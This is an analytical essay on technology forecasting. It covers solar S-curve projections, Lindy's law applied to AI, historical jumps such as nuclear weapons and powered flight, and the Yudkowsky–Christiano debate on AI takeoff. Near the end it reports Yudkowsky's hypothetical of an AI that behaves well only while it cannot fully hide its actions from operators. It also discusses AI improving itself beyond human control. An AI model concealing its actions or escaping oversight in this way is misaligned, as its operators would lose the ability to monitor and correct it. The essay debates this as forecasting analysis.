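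*A quick investigation of solar PV projections* points out that the IEA raised its starting point every year to match the new data but kept projecting flat annual installations from there. On a logistic curve, annual additions peak when the total reaches half of its ceiling. Each outlook therefore implied that solar was near its midpoint, and the next one moved the midpoint to a later date.

Unearthed reports that the IEA defends these scenarios by saying they are not forecasts and only work out where existing policies would lead. This is a fair point about the outlooks, since governments kept adding support, but it does not cover the agency's explicit short-term forecasts. Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021) reports that the IEA's 2021 forecast of that year's growth in renewable power was nearly 40 per cent higher than the one it had made a year earlier. One reason was that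 more Chinese projects than expected were going ahead without extra subsidies. Solar had become cheap enough to spread without them, so a scenario based on current policy left out a major cause of growth.

However, pv magazine reports that a peer-reviewed study of the IEA's outlooks from 1993 to 2022 found their projections of total energy demand largely accurate. Total demand changes slowly, so even a crude projection of it is fairly accurate.

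The IEA's latest forecast again has annual solar additions staying flat. Touriño Jacobo (2026), in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*, reports 3,600 GW of additions over six years, almost exactly the 2025 rate. PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026) reports that additions grew by 12 per cent in 2025. If they kept growing at that rate, they would total about 5,500 GW over the same six years.

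This time forecasters have a specific reason to expect a pause. China installed more than half of the 2025 total, and its developers hurried to finish projects before the government replaced fixed prices with auctions. Installation there slowed in the second half of the year. Solarserver's *IEA erwartet Zubau der Photovoltaik bis 2031 um 3.600 Gigawatt* (2026) reports that the IEA expects China's share of new renewable capacity to fall from over 60 per cent to an average of 53 per cent. The agency's poor record is a reason to doubt this forecast, but it is not evidence that additions will keep rising.

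Total solar capacity would keep growing quickly even if annual additions stayed flat. The 605 GW added in 2025 raised the world total by about 28 per cent, to roughly 2,800 GW. Another 3,600 GW would more than double that total.

### An S-curve and an exponential side by side

The next table compares a logistic curve with an exponential to show how long an S-curve keeps looking like one. Both start at 1 and initially grow at a rate of 0.3, or about 35 per cent a year, but the logistic curve has a ceiling of 100.

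| Year | S-curve | Exponential | Exponential higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 4 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 2% |
| 8 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 10% |
| 10 | 16.9 | 20.1 | 19% |
| 12.5 | 30.0 | 42.5 | 41% |
| 15.3 | 49.9 | 98.5 | 98% |
| 20 | 80.3 | 403 | 402% |

This comparison assumes that the initial growth rate is known, which makes the curves seem easy to tell apart at 30 per cent of the ceiling. In practice, a forecaster has to estimate the rate from the same data, and a slightly lower estimate hides most of the difference.

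An exponential fitted to the S-curve's annual values up to 10 per cent of the ceiling is off by less than 2 per cent in every year. The largest error is about 8 per cent when the fit includes values up to 30 per cent of the ceiling, and about 21 per cent when it includes values up to 50 per cent. Real data are often no more accurate than that. For example, *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), an Oxford doctoral thesis, uses two figures from different sources for the world's solar capacity in 2024, one 19 per cent higher than the other.

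The two curves' forecasts differ far more than their fits to the early data. The exponential fitted to the first eight years predicts 325 in year 20, about four times the S-curve's actual value of 80.

Growth rates show a slowdown earlier than levels do. On a logistic curve, the growth rate has fallen by a tenth when the quantity reaches 10 per cent of its ceiling, by three tenths at 30 per cent and by half at 50 per cent. In an industry whose growth swings by more than a tenth from year to year, the first of these falls is invisible. A fall of a half should be visible, but by then the quantity is halfway to its ceiling.

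### Why fitted ceilings come out too low

Wagenvoort finds that estimates of the ceiling from early data are usually too low. If early data were merely uninformative, the estimates would be too high about as often as too low.

He tested the fitting method on artificial data with a known ceiling. If L is the ceiling, Y the amount at time t, k the growth rate and t₀ the date of the midpoint, a logistic curve satisfies

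ln(Y/(L − Y)) = k(t − t₀)

The right-hand side is a straight line in t. A forecaster who doesn't know L can try many values and keep the one that puts the transformed data closest to a straight line. Wagenvoort ran this procedure on 10,000 simulated series for each stage of growth, with random noise that moved early values by about 10 per cent.

When the data stopped at 5 per cent of the true ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was 0.4 times the correct value. Half of the estimates lay between 0.2 and 0.55 times the correct value, and the estimated midpoint was typically three years too early. The bias persisted until the data covered 30 to 40 per cent of the curve. It also appeared with other kinds of noise and with the Gompertz curve, an S-curve whose steepest point comes at 37 per cent of the ceiling.

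A cruder method, which fits the curve directly to the amounts, gave a median estimate of 0.7 times the true ceiling. But the middle half of its estimates ranged from 0.2 to 20 times, so a single forecast made this way is almost useless.

The estimated growth rate was about right at every stage, because the slope of the early data shows it directly. The ceiling barely affects the early data, so many combinations of ceiling and midpoint fit almost equally well. *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017) is more pessimistic, arguing that when one technology replaces another, a forecaster needs data from beyond the midpoint to measure even the speed of the change. Wagenvoort's simulated data followed a logistic curve with added noise, but real industries may not follow one.

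He suggests that this bias helps explain why forecasters underestimated solar power. It can explain forecasts made by fitting S-curves, but it explains the IEA's outlooks less well, since the agency based those on assumptions about policy.

Wagenvoort also offers a correction, in which he simulates new data with the estimated growth rate and noise, measures how far the fitted ceilings fall short of the true ones, and scales up the original estimate by that amount. In the simulations this removed nearly all of the median error. For solar, the corrected curve reaches about 9,000 GW in 2030, which would require total capacity to grow by about 30 per cent a year from 2024. If annual additions grew by 12 per cent a year after 2025, the 2030 total would be only about 7,100 GW. Wagenvoort presents the solar figure as an illustration of the method. The correction works less well on data as noisy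 as solar's, which have about five times the noise he used in his main simulations.

### The growth of 120 technologies

Wagenvoort, Lafond and Farmer then looked at technologies that had already levelled off, so that they could check forecasts against the outcome. They collected 1,362 series and kept 120, from canals to mobile phones, each of which had reached at least 80 per cent of its estimated ceiling. Most of the growth paths fit a variant of the logistic curve:

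dY/dt = kY(1 − (Y/L)^β)

With β = 1 this is the ordinary logistic. They found that β = 2/3 works better, with growth starting to slow earlier. At 10 per cent of the ceiling, the growth rate has already fallen by 22 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the ordinary logistic. Annual additions peak at 46 per cent of the ceiling, and the final approach takes longer than the initial rise.

After every series was rescaled to the same ceiling, growth rate and starting date, this one curve accounted for 93 per cent of the variation. That figure is less impressive than it sounds because the ceiling, growth rate and date were chosen separately for each technology using its whole history, which alone would make most S-shaped series look alike.

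The hindcasts are better evidence. The researchers forecast each technology's growth from when it had reached 5 per cent of its eventual ceiling. Only 68 of the technologies had enough early data for this. To avoid relying on a few early points alone, the researchers started from the range of growth rates and noise seen across the whole collection. The typical forecast was within a factor of two of the outcome, even decades ahead, and forecasts from 25 or 50 per cent of the ceiling were considerably better. The curve with β = 2/3 was more accurate than the ordinary logistic at every forecast horizon. Gompertz forecasts were slightly better over short horizons but systematically too low.

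A median error of a factor of two is good for forecasts that sometimes reach a century ahead, though many individual forecasts missed by more. The stated ranges were somewhat too narrow, so the researchers widened them to match the errors in the hindcasts. They had also chosen β using the complete histories, which no forecaster at the time had.

The choice of technologies matters more, as it did in the cost data. All 120 succeeded, grew along an S-curve and levelled off, and the researchers removed any later decline from the data. Someone forecasting a new technology doesn't even know whether it has reached 5 or 50 per cent of its ceiling.

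Their forecast for wind is proportionally much narrower than their forecast for solar because wind's growth has started to slow. They estimate that wind has reached between 12 and 63 per cent of its ceiling. Their 90 per cent range for wind power in 2050 is 4 to 17 petawatt-hours a year, compared with 31 for all the world's electricity in 2024. Solar is still growing almost exponentially, so it could be at anywhere from 0.3 to 14 per cent of its ceiling. Its range for 2050 is 13 to 470 petawatt-hours a year, with a median of about 80. The top of that range is 36 times the bottom, even with 50 years of data and 120 earlier technologies for comparison.

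### Steady improvement and chains of S-curves

Forecasters of AI disagree about how industries normally develop. Some think most industries grow along a fast S-curve, reach a plateau and often decline. Others reply that chips, farming, manufacturing and batteries have improved fairly steadily for decades or longer, and that a fast S-curve is the exception.

Much of this disagreement is about what to measure. The 120 series mostly record adoption or output. Adoption has a limit, because a household needs only so many refrigerators, but productivity has no obvious limit. The cost data that Farmer and Lafond collected support the case for steady improvement, since many technologies each improved at a consistent rate for decades.

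Supporters of the S-curve view think several of the lines on the same cost charts flatten. They also argue that an industry's steady progress can come from cheaper inputs while its own methods don't improve. Testing this would require holding input prices constant, as McNerney and colleagues partly did when they separated the causes of cheaper coal power, but few industries have data that good.

Both patterns can occur together if a long trend is a series of S-curves. *The socio-economic impact of a breakthrough in the particle accelerators' technology* (2018) notes that the energy of particle accelerators rose mainly because physicists kept introducing new kinds of machine, rather than because they improved existing ones. Aircraft went from propellers to jets in the same way. A sceptic can then correctly predict that the present technology will reach its limits and still be wrong about the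 trend, because engineers find a replacement that the sceptic had not considered.

The weakness of this view is that it gives no estimate of how long the gap before the next S-curve will last. The official airspeed record stood for six and a half years before jets broke it, and the real gap was shorter, because a German rocket plane secretly flew at 1,004 km/h in 1941. The SR-71's record, set in 1976, has stood for 50 years. Someone who had seen only the earlier gap would have expected a faster plane by the mid-1980s.

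### Lindy's law

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that anyone without a model of what drives a trend should default to Lindy's law, the rule that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. His examples of S-curves that people predicted too early include solar power, a curve fitted to AI's time horizons, and the United Nations' repeated projections that falling birth rates would level off.

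The rule follows from one assumption, which is that the observer arrives at a random moment in the trend's life. Let a be its age and u the fraction of its life that has passed, so that u is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The whole life is a/u. The trend lasts more than t further years if a/u is greater than a + t, which means that u is less than a/(a + t). The probability of that is

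a/(a + t)

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that the trend survives another t years is then 7/(7 + t). The chance that it survives another two years is 7/9, so the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, which is his figure of 22 per cent. By the same formula, the trend has an even chance of surviving another seven years.

The median remaining life is therefore seven years. Alexander also calls seven years the average, but under this formula the small chance of an enormously long trend makes the average infinite, and so useless. The average is the area under the survival curve, and the area up to time T is 7 ln(1 + T/7), which grows without limit as T increases.

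The result also depends on when the trend began, which the rule does not determine. If it began in 2017, the year Alexander gives for the earliest GPT model, the chance that it will end within two years is 18 per cent. If a new trend began in 2024, the chance is 50 per cent.

Alexander applies the rule to the time before a trend changes shape, so a trend can "end" by speeding up as well as by levelling off. The 22 per cent covers both possibilities, and the chance that AI levels off within two years would therefore be lower.

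Lindy's law also assumes that old trends are less likely to end soon than young ones. If a trend instead had a constant 10 per cent risk of ending each year, the chance that it would end within two years would be 19 per cent at any age. If it were approaching a physical limit, the risk would rise with age. The efficiency of coal plants had improved for about 80 years by 1960, but that was a poor reason to expect another 80 years of improvement.

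The assumption that people examine a trend at a random moment is also doubtful. When a trend is attracting attention, perhaps because it has just sped up or seems to be slowing, people ask whether it will last.

Alexander argues that anyone who says AI will stop short of some alarming level should either present a model or explain why they reject Lindy's law. That is a reasonable demand of someone whose only argument is that all exponentials become S-curves. But Lindy's law also gives a 50 per cent chance that the trend changes by 2033, so it equally weakens the case for being confident that the trend will continue.

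The airspeed record grew quickly from 1906 to 1965. Someone who used the rule each year to predict that this growth would continue for at least as long again would have been right until early 1936 and wrong after that. The rule gives correct predictions for the first half of any trend's life and incorrect ones for the second, whatever the trend's length. An engineer in 1965 trying to judge whether the growth would continue could learn more from how hot the air around an aircraft gets at Mach 3 and how many customers wanted faster aircraft than from the age of the trend.

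## Nuclear weapons, powered flight and sudden advances

The official airspeed record starts at 41 km/h, after people had learned to fly. Before then, the top speed of an aeroplane was zero, and no percentage growth rate leads from zero to 41 km/h. People who expect AI to pass through a long weak stage are relying on how new technologies usually begin, but a few technologies seem to have begun at full strength.

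### Measuring a jump in years

Researchers at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, spent about five years collecting such cases. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as an advance that delivers at once many years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the machine arrived 95 years early.

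The size of a jump depends on which curve the researchers extend. From 1637 to 1876, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships made eleven jumps of 10 to 100 years ahead of the earlier trend if that trend was linear or exponential, but none if it was hyperbolic. The method also ignores delays, so a century without improvement followed by a century's worth of expected progress in one day counts as no jump.

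The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty trends contained at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 contained one of at least a hundred years. Many of the 39 larger jumps meant little because the earlier data were too sparse or erratic to show a trend, so a researcher judged whether each one clearly broke with what came before. Fourteen did, in 12 of the trends, and ten events produced all 14.

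| Advance | Measure | Years of earlier progress gained |
|---|---|---|
| Transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| Fairey Delta 2, 1956 | Airspeed | 19 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which any material superconducts | 140 |
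| Penicillin, 1940s | American deaths from syphilis | Under 10 |
| Particle accelerators | Energy of the particles | Under 10 |
| Chess programs, 1984–2018 | Playing strength | Under 10 |

Large, clear jumps appeared in 12 of 38 trends (32 per cent), but the rate in technology generally is probably lower, because the researchers went looking for jumps. They asked for examples on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty for more, and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. AI Impacts (2019) describes the resulting cases as "heavily skewed" towards large discontinuities, and the main study treats its rate as a loose upper bound. A separate survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its guess is that a stricter check would confirm a third of them, or 4 in 50.

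AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reports that jumps of more than about ten years' progress seem rare on measures that people care about, but it leaves out the jump that a measure makes when it first rises from zero. This omission matters more for AI, because the low rate applies to technologies that already work and is much weaker evidence about the first machine to do something that no machine could do before.

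Large jumps were also more common in trends that measured a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in trends that measured something closer to the product's purpose. Eleven of the 16 feature trends had a large jump, compared with none of the other six, though six is a small sample.

### Explosives before and after 1945

TNT releases roughly 4 megajoules per kilogram, and every explosive before 1945 was within a factor of about three of that. The Nagasaki bomb released as much energy as 21,000 tons of TNT, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated explosive power of nuclear weapons deliverable in first strike* (2026). It weighed a little under 5 tonnes, so it released about 4,500 times as much energy per kilogram as TNT.

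AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts this jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, and a short calculation gives the same answer. Gunpowder, which the series dates to about the year 800, has roughly half the power of TNT, and the best explosive of 1942 had about 1.8 times the power of TNT. That is a 3.6-fold improvement in 1,142 years, or 0.11 per cent a year. The bomb was a 2,500-fold improvement on the 1942 explosive, which would have taken about 7,000 years at that rate.

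The number of years is so large partly because chemists had improved explosives so slowly. Other assumptions about the earlier trend change the exact figure but still give more than 3,000 years, so the conclusion holds. AI Impacts attributes the jump to the gap between the energy in chemical bonds and the energy in atomic nuclei, rather than to the chain reaction. Gradual improvements to chemical explosives could not have narrowed that gap much.

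Measured by cost, the jump disappears. AI Impacts estimated what each weapon or explosive cost for the energy of one ton of TNT, in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, including development | $111,000 |
| Planned American warheads, 2013 | $400 |

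Energy from the early bombs cost more than energy from TNT, and more than ten times as much once development is included. AI Impacts admits that the evidence is thin. The prices for ordinary explosives leave out the rest of the bomb. The $16,800 figure comes from an anecdote about the Nagasaki raid, in which an admiral asked the pilot before take-off what his bomb had cost and the pilot answered, "About $25 million." Without a longer series of prices, nobody can say how many years of progress the change in cost represents.

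Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, considers why cost might change smoothly when power does not. One possible explanation is that people start a project as soon as it is worth the money, so extremely cost-effective projects rarely appear suddenly. She rejects this explanation for nuclear weapons because most physicists had thought the bomb impossible a few years earlier, and nobody had been waiting for the price to fall. Her other explanation is that people search hardest for improvements in what they care about most, and usually find many small ones.

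An air force cares about the number of flights as well as the price of energy. A B-29 bomber carried at most about 9 tonnes, so 20,000 tonnes of TNT would have taken more than 2,000 flights, while the atomic bomb took one. But one big explosion wastes much of its energy on the area nearest to it. The usual correction, for which Our World in Data uses the term "equivalent megaton", raises a bomb's energy to the power of two thirds. On that basis, a 20,000-ton bomb does the damage of about 740 one-ton bombs, which some 80 fully loaded B-29s could have carried. The correction covers blast but not radiation. It reduces the atomic bomb's advantage in flights from more than 2,000-fold to about 80-fold, and it implies that the bomb cost far more than TNT for the same area destroyed.

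The work that led to the bomb took years. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and physicists in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942. According to *How Have Nuclear Weapons Evolved Since Oppenheimer and the Trinity Test?* (Park, 2023), the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, took three years, and the attack on Hiroshima came only weeks after the first test. The project cost more than $20 billion in 2014 dollars, and about 90 per cent of that went on factories and producing uranium and plutonium.

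Someone who tracked the power of explosives would have had no warning of the atomic bomb, because the Manhattan Project was secret and built no weak bombs first, although anyone with access to its accounts would have had years of warning. Uranium and plutonium were so scarce that a useless early version would have wasted years of output, and a chain reaction can't sustain itself without a minimum amount of material. Technologies are more likely to pass through a weak stage when people can build bad versions cheaply.

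### Powered flight before and after 1903

Inventors could build crude aeroplanes cheaply. Otto Lilienthal made about 2,000 glides in Germany in the 1890s, and in 1896 Samuel Langley's uncrewed, steam-powered model flew about a kilometre. The Wright brothers flew gliders from 1900 and tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel. On 17 December 1903 they made four powered flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds and covering 260 metres.

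Few people took the earlier work as a warning. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* quotes the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who dismissed heavier-than-air flight as "impractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible". Gliders, a weaker form of the technology, had carried people for years, but they did not persuade him that powered flight was coming.

AI Impacts' airspeed series begins with the Wrights, so it cannot measure the arrival of powered flight. From then until 1976, it has only one jump of more than ten years of progress, the 19 years gained by the Fairey Delta 2 in 1956. The Wrights' aeroplane stayed within a few metres of the ground, so it was no advance in altitude. Balloonists had reached 4,000 metres in 1784, which AI Impacts counts as a jump of 1,032 years, and 7,280 metres by 1803.

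Aeroplanes brought a large jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic in 1919, when a converted bomber flew across non-stop at 106 knots. The fastest liners managed less than 30. Between 1903 and 1919, the distance an aeroplane could fly had grown from 260 metres to about 3,000 kilometres, doubling every 14 months. Someone who tracked only the fastest Atlantic crossing would have missed this fast but fairly regular growth. They would have seen ships improving slowly until an aeroplane had just enough range to reach the other side.

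The aeroplane therefore did go through a weak stage, which lasted more than 15 years. But its ability to cross an ocean, which mattered to shipping companies and navies, came suddenly, because a plane that can fly only nine tenths of the way cannot make the crossing.

### A pile just short of critical

Eliezer Yudkowsky expects advanced AI to arrive like this, with little visible effect until it crosses some threshold. In his debate with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), he grants that every invention has precursors. But the nuclear pile that almost worked existed only about an hour before the first one that did. The Wrights built prototypes, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80 per cent slower.

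The pile, a stack of uranium and graphite, shows how a tiny change in a cause can produce an enormous change in its effect. If each fission sets off an average of *k* further fissions, a million fissions lead to 1,000,000 × *k*ⁿ fissions after *n* rounds. After 10,000 rounds, that is about 45 if *k* is 0.999 and about 22 billion if *k* is 1.001. Christiano had argued that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it. Yudkowsky replies that the mediocre version might come only a month or an hour earlier.

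However, the people who built the pile in Chicago were not surprised when it worked. Below the threshold, each neutron from an outside source leads on average to a total of 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons, including itself. That is 10 when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Enrico Fermi's team knew the theory and counted neutrons as they added each layer, so they could calculate in advance which layer would make the pile critical.

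Nobody has an equivalent theory for AI. Astral Codex Ten quotes Yudkowsky as saying that smooth trends could have predicted the sudden changes if people had already watched AI develop on a few other planets. Without that experience, a forecaster may know when a language model will reach a certain score at predicting text but not what it will be able to do at that score.

Scott Alexander doubts that the pile is a good comparison. Neutrons escape or get absorbed, so a chain reaction can die out, but an AI that finds an improvement keeps it. He thinks any AI that can reliably improve itself is already "critical" in some sense. The important questions are then how fast it improves and whether discoveries get harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them. His objection weakens the argument for a sharp threshold, but it allows growth to be both smooth and extremely fast.

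Yudkowsky also gives an example that doesn't involve self-improvement. An AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it does from its operators has good reason to behave well, because they would probably catch it if it didn't. It loses that reason once it can hide everything, so a small gain in ability could completely change its behaviour, just as a small increase in range allowed aeroplanes to cross the Atlantic.

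### Money, secrets and chimpanzees

Christiano's best argument is that if an AI could improve itself beyond human control within a day, an earlier and slightly worse system could presumably have done so in a month, and would have finished first. He therefore expects AI to take over research from people when it is about as fast as they are, rather than thousands of times faster.

Christiano also thinks that sudden gains are a sign that a field was neglected. Yudkowsky often cites AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, as a break in a trend. Christiano replies that such jumps happen when a large laboratory enters a field that individual programmers had been working on, and that even AlphaGo's jump amounted to only a few years of progress. He expects that once companies have invested trillions of dollars in AI, somebody will already have made the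 easy gains.

Yudkowsky's best reply is that investors fund the approaches they can see. The Wrights' budget was negligible compared with total spending on ships, trains and other transport, as was prewar spending on nuclear physics compared with military research. A trillion-dollar industry could still leave one odd approach almost unexplored. To expect otherwise is to assume that investors already know roughly how to build advanced AI, and Yudkowsky thinks this has rarely been true of major inventions. The history of the atomic bomb supports him. AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* notes that the United States tried to build one almost as soon as it realised it could, so there was no long period of competition in which rivals might have filled the gap.

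Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about what human evolution implies for AI. Chimpanzees have most of the same brain structures as people but far less than a tenth of their effect on the world, which Yudkowsky takes as evidence that a small change in design can produce a huge range of new abilities. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI companies are trying to make their products useful and will take any easy improvement they find. Alexander thinks Christiano has the stronger argument. Christiano's reply explains why the evolutionary jump might not recur, but it gives no reason to expect smooth growth.

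### Two doublings of world output

Christiano forecasts that world output will double within four years before it first doubles within one. A doubling in four years means growth of 19 per cent a year, over six times the recent rate, although the forecast sounds like one of slow change. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how little time the forecast allows, using a model in which AI can replace any worker and its output triples every year. The table adds the assumptions that human output grows by 3 per cent a year and that human and AI output are both 100 in year 4.

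| Year | Output of people | Output of AI | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.8 | 1.2 | 90.1 | |
| 1 | 91.5 | 3.7 | 95.2 | 6% |
| 2 | 94.3 | 11.1 | 105.4 | 11% |
| 3 | 97.1 | 33.3 | 130.4 | 24% |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 53% |
| 5 | 103 | 300 | 403 | 102% |

World output more than doubles over the first four years and then doubles again in the fifth, so this scenario counts as a slow takeoff. Yet AI grows from about 1 per cent of the economy to half of it in four years.

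If AI's output quadrupled every year instead, the first one-year doubling of world output would begin when AI produced about half as much as people did. World output would have risen by only about two thirds in the previous four years, so Christiano's forecast would fail. Growth is perfectly smooth in both versions, so a smooth curve could fail his test. In this model, the result depends on whether AI's output grows faster or slower than about threefold a year.

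History provides little evidence about growth this fast. AI Impacts searched for periods when world output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. Its candidates include the millennia between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, but the output figures for those years are mostly guesses about population. Christiano puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten. In 2022, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave his slow-takeoff scenario a 69 per cent chance.

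### An observation that would separate them

Christiano and Yudkowsky spent much of their conversation looking for something to bet on. This was hard because Yudkowsky also expects ordinary economic growth until very near the end. He thinks regulators will keep useful AI out of housing, medicine and transport, so a system could become dangerous before its predecessors had changed the economy much. A decade of normal growth would fit his view, and also Christiano's if advanced AI were still far off.

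Yudkowsky and Christiano came closest to agreeing about what a year of 10 per cent growth in world output would mean. Yudkowsky said that it would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario, provided that AI was clearly the cause and the growth was not a rebound from something like a pandemic. No such year has happened yet. In the model above, growth reaches 10 per cent in year 2, three years before output doubles in a single year. Christiano worried that this signal might come too late to be useful.

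Yudkowsky and Christiano later bet on whether an AI would soon win the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Yudkowsky thought slightly more likely than Christiano did. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, a year after a DeepMind system reached the silver-medal standard. The result slightly favours Yudkowsky, who had expected faster progress, but it is weak evidence about whether progress comes in jumps.

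The speed of AI research would be a better test, and it should give an answer sooner than world output. Yudkowsky doubts anyone can measure it, but Christiano suggests recording how quickly a fixed task comes to need less computing power. If Christiano is right, that rate should climb noticeably while people are still doing much of the research, as AI first makes the whole field somewhat faster and then twice as fast. If Yudkowsky is right, AI could help with many parts of the work and barely change the overall rate until one system crosses the threshold.

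Even if the evidence clearly favoured Christiano, there might not be much time. In one of his illustrations, once AI has doubled the speed of research, the next doubling takes six months and the one after that takes three. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the last, the infinite series would take one year in total. He also concedes that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI for research, or were unable to, and then one day started.

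## When a likeness between curves supports a forecast

Christiano and Yudkowsky drew opposite forecasts from the same history of aeroplanes and atomic bombs, so knowing the history did not settle their dispute. People who compare AI with iron have the same trouble, and they rarely write out their argument in full. One version goes like this:

1. Iron production stayed low for a very long time and then rose steeply.
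2. AI has so far followed the same path.
3. From the point that AI has now reached, iron production went on rising.
4. So AI will go on rising too.

Each step of the argument can fail. Cumulative iron production has only risen, but annual production has stalled for decades and sometimes fallen. Whether AI has followed the same path depends on what the forecaster measures, since chip spending and test scores can follow quite different curves.

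It is even harder to say which point on iron's curve AI has reached. If AI today is like iron in 1800, two centuries of growth lie ahead, but if it is like iron in 1974, the next 25 years will be almost flat. By both dates, iron production had started slowly and then risen steeply, so the shape of AI's curve so far does not show which date is the right match.

The conclusion also assumes that whatever kept iron production rising is at work in AI. Most people who make the comparison never name it.

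### What a slow start is worth as evidence

For example, a forecaster might think there is a 50 per cent chance that AI will keep growing at its present rate for the next five years, a 30 per cent chance that it will level off and a 20 per cent chance that it will accelerate. The forecaster then learns that AI had a slow start. How much should the forecaster change these probabilities?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, compares how strongly each forecast predicted the observation:

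new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if growth continues ÷ chance of it if AI levels off)

A slow start was almost certain under all three forecasts, so the fraction is 0.99/0.99, or 1, and the odds stay at 50 to 30. The table also includes a more useful observation, that AI's growth rate has fallen by a third over two years.

| | Growth continues | AI levels off | AI accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
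| Starting chance | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Chance of a slow start on this forecast | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Chance after learning of the slow start | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Chance of the fall in growth on this forecast | 10% | 60% | 5% |
| Chance after learning of the fall as well | 21% | 75% | 4% |

The fall in the growth rate is evidence that AI is levelling off, because such a fall is six times as likely if AI is levelling off as it is if growth is continuing. A steep recent rise would be nearly as uninformative as the slow start, because an S-curve also rises steeply in the middle.

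A forecaster can also take the starting chances from history. Suppose the forecaster finds 40 earlier trends of the same kind and about the same age. If 24 of them continued over the following five years, 12 levelled off and 4 accelerated, the starting chances are 60, 30 and 10 per cent. All 40 started slowly, but these chances are based on what happened afterwards, which differed from case to case. With so few cases, the 30 per cent figure has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and it applies to AI only if AI is typical of the group. For technology, the hindcasts of cost trends come closest to such a count. Forecasters who have no count at all can use Lindy's law instead.

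Iron is a single example, and people don't choose it at random. Someone who argues that AI will keep growing can always find a trend that kept growing, and someone who expects a plateau can cite the airspeed record. The audience will almost certainly hear an example that supports the speaker's forecast whether or not that forecast is right, so hearing one should change the odds as little as the slow start did.

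### Choosing the cases, the measure and the dates

Technologies that failed rarely appear on charts. Of the 66 technologies whose costs Farmer and Lafond collected, 53, or 80 per cent, had clearly improved. Someone who saw only those 53 would think technologies always improve. If another 66 had failed before anybody recorded their prices, the true share that improved would be 40 per cent.

A forecaster can also choose the measure after seeing the results. The atomic bomb was thousands of years ahead of the earlier trend in energy per kilogram, but energy from the bomb cost more than energy from TNT. A writer can therefore present the bomb as a sudden jump by comparing energy by weight, or as gradual change by comparing it by cost.

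The start date can matter as much. Suppose someone in 2000 wanted to forecast world pig iron output in 2025. Growth since 1950 had averaged 2.9 per cent a year, which gives a forecast of about 1,185 million tonnes. Growth since 1974 had averaged 0.4 per cent, which gives about 640 million. Actual output was 1,271 million tonnes. The 1950 start date gave the closer forecast, but only by luck, because neither growth rate contained information about China's coming building boom.

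The choice between a linear and a logarithmic axis affects which period of growth looks exceptional. World pig iron output rose by 378 million tonnes between 1950 and 1974 and by 467 million between 2000 and 2010. The later rise is taller on a linear axis, but the earlier one is more than twice as tall on a logarithmic axis because output nearly quadrupled in the first period and did not quite double in the second.

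A forecaster still has to choose a reference class. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a centre for research on technology policy, takes Moore's law as the best historical analogy for machine intelligence. Computing power had grown by 60 per cent a year, doubling about every 18 months. The post had first ruled out faster-than-exponential growth, but it did so too hastily, because growth can be faster than exponential for a while without ever becoming infinite.

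*The Weak Inside View* (Yudkowsky, 2008) quotes Hanson, who made a different choice. Hanson grouped AI with past speed-ups in growth, such as farming and industry, and so expected the economy to end up doubling every week to every month. A contributor to an online forum grouped AI with beliefs that a new world is coming, which have all been wrong so far. The three choices give a doubling time of 18 months, a doubling time of a few weeks, and no doubling at all.

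Forecasters can choose between reference classes by preferring the closest cases. In *The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue by Yudkowsky, a character observes that someone who has watched many people sleep can predict how long the next person will sleep, but should be less sure about a cat. Another character asks what will stop software managers from claiming that their project differs from other projects as much as a cat does from a person. The answer is that such managers are fools. That may be true, but it doesn't help forecasters measure how much AI differs from the earlier cases.

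### Hanson and Yudkowsky on analogy

In November 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on their shared blog. Their largest disagreement was over whether a single AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 per cent and thought that Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent. Hanson relied on the record of past speed-ups, but Yudkowsky thought that record could not support Hanson's conclusions.

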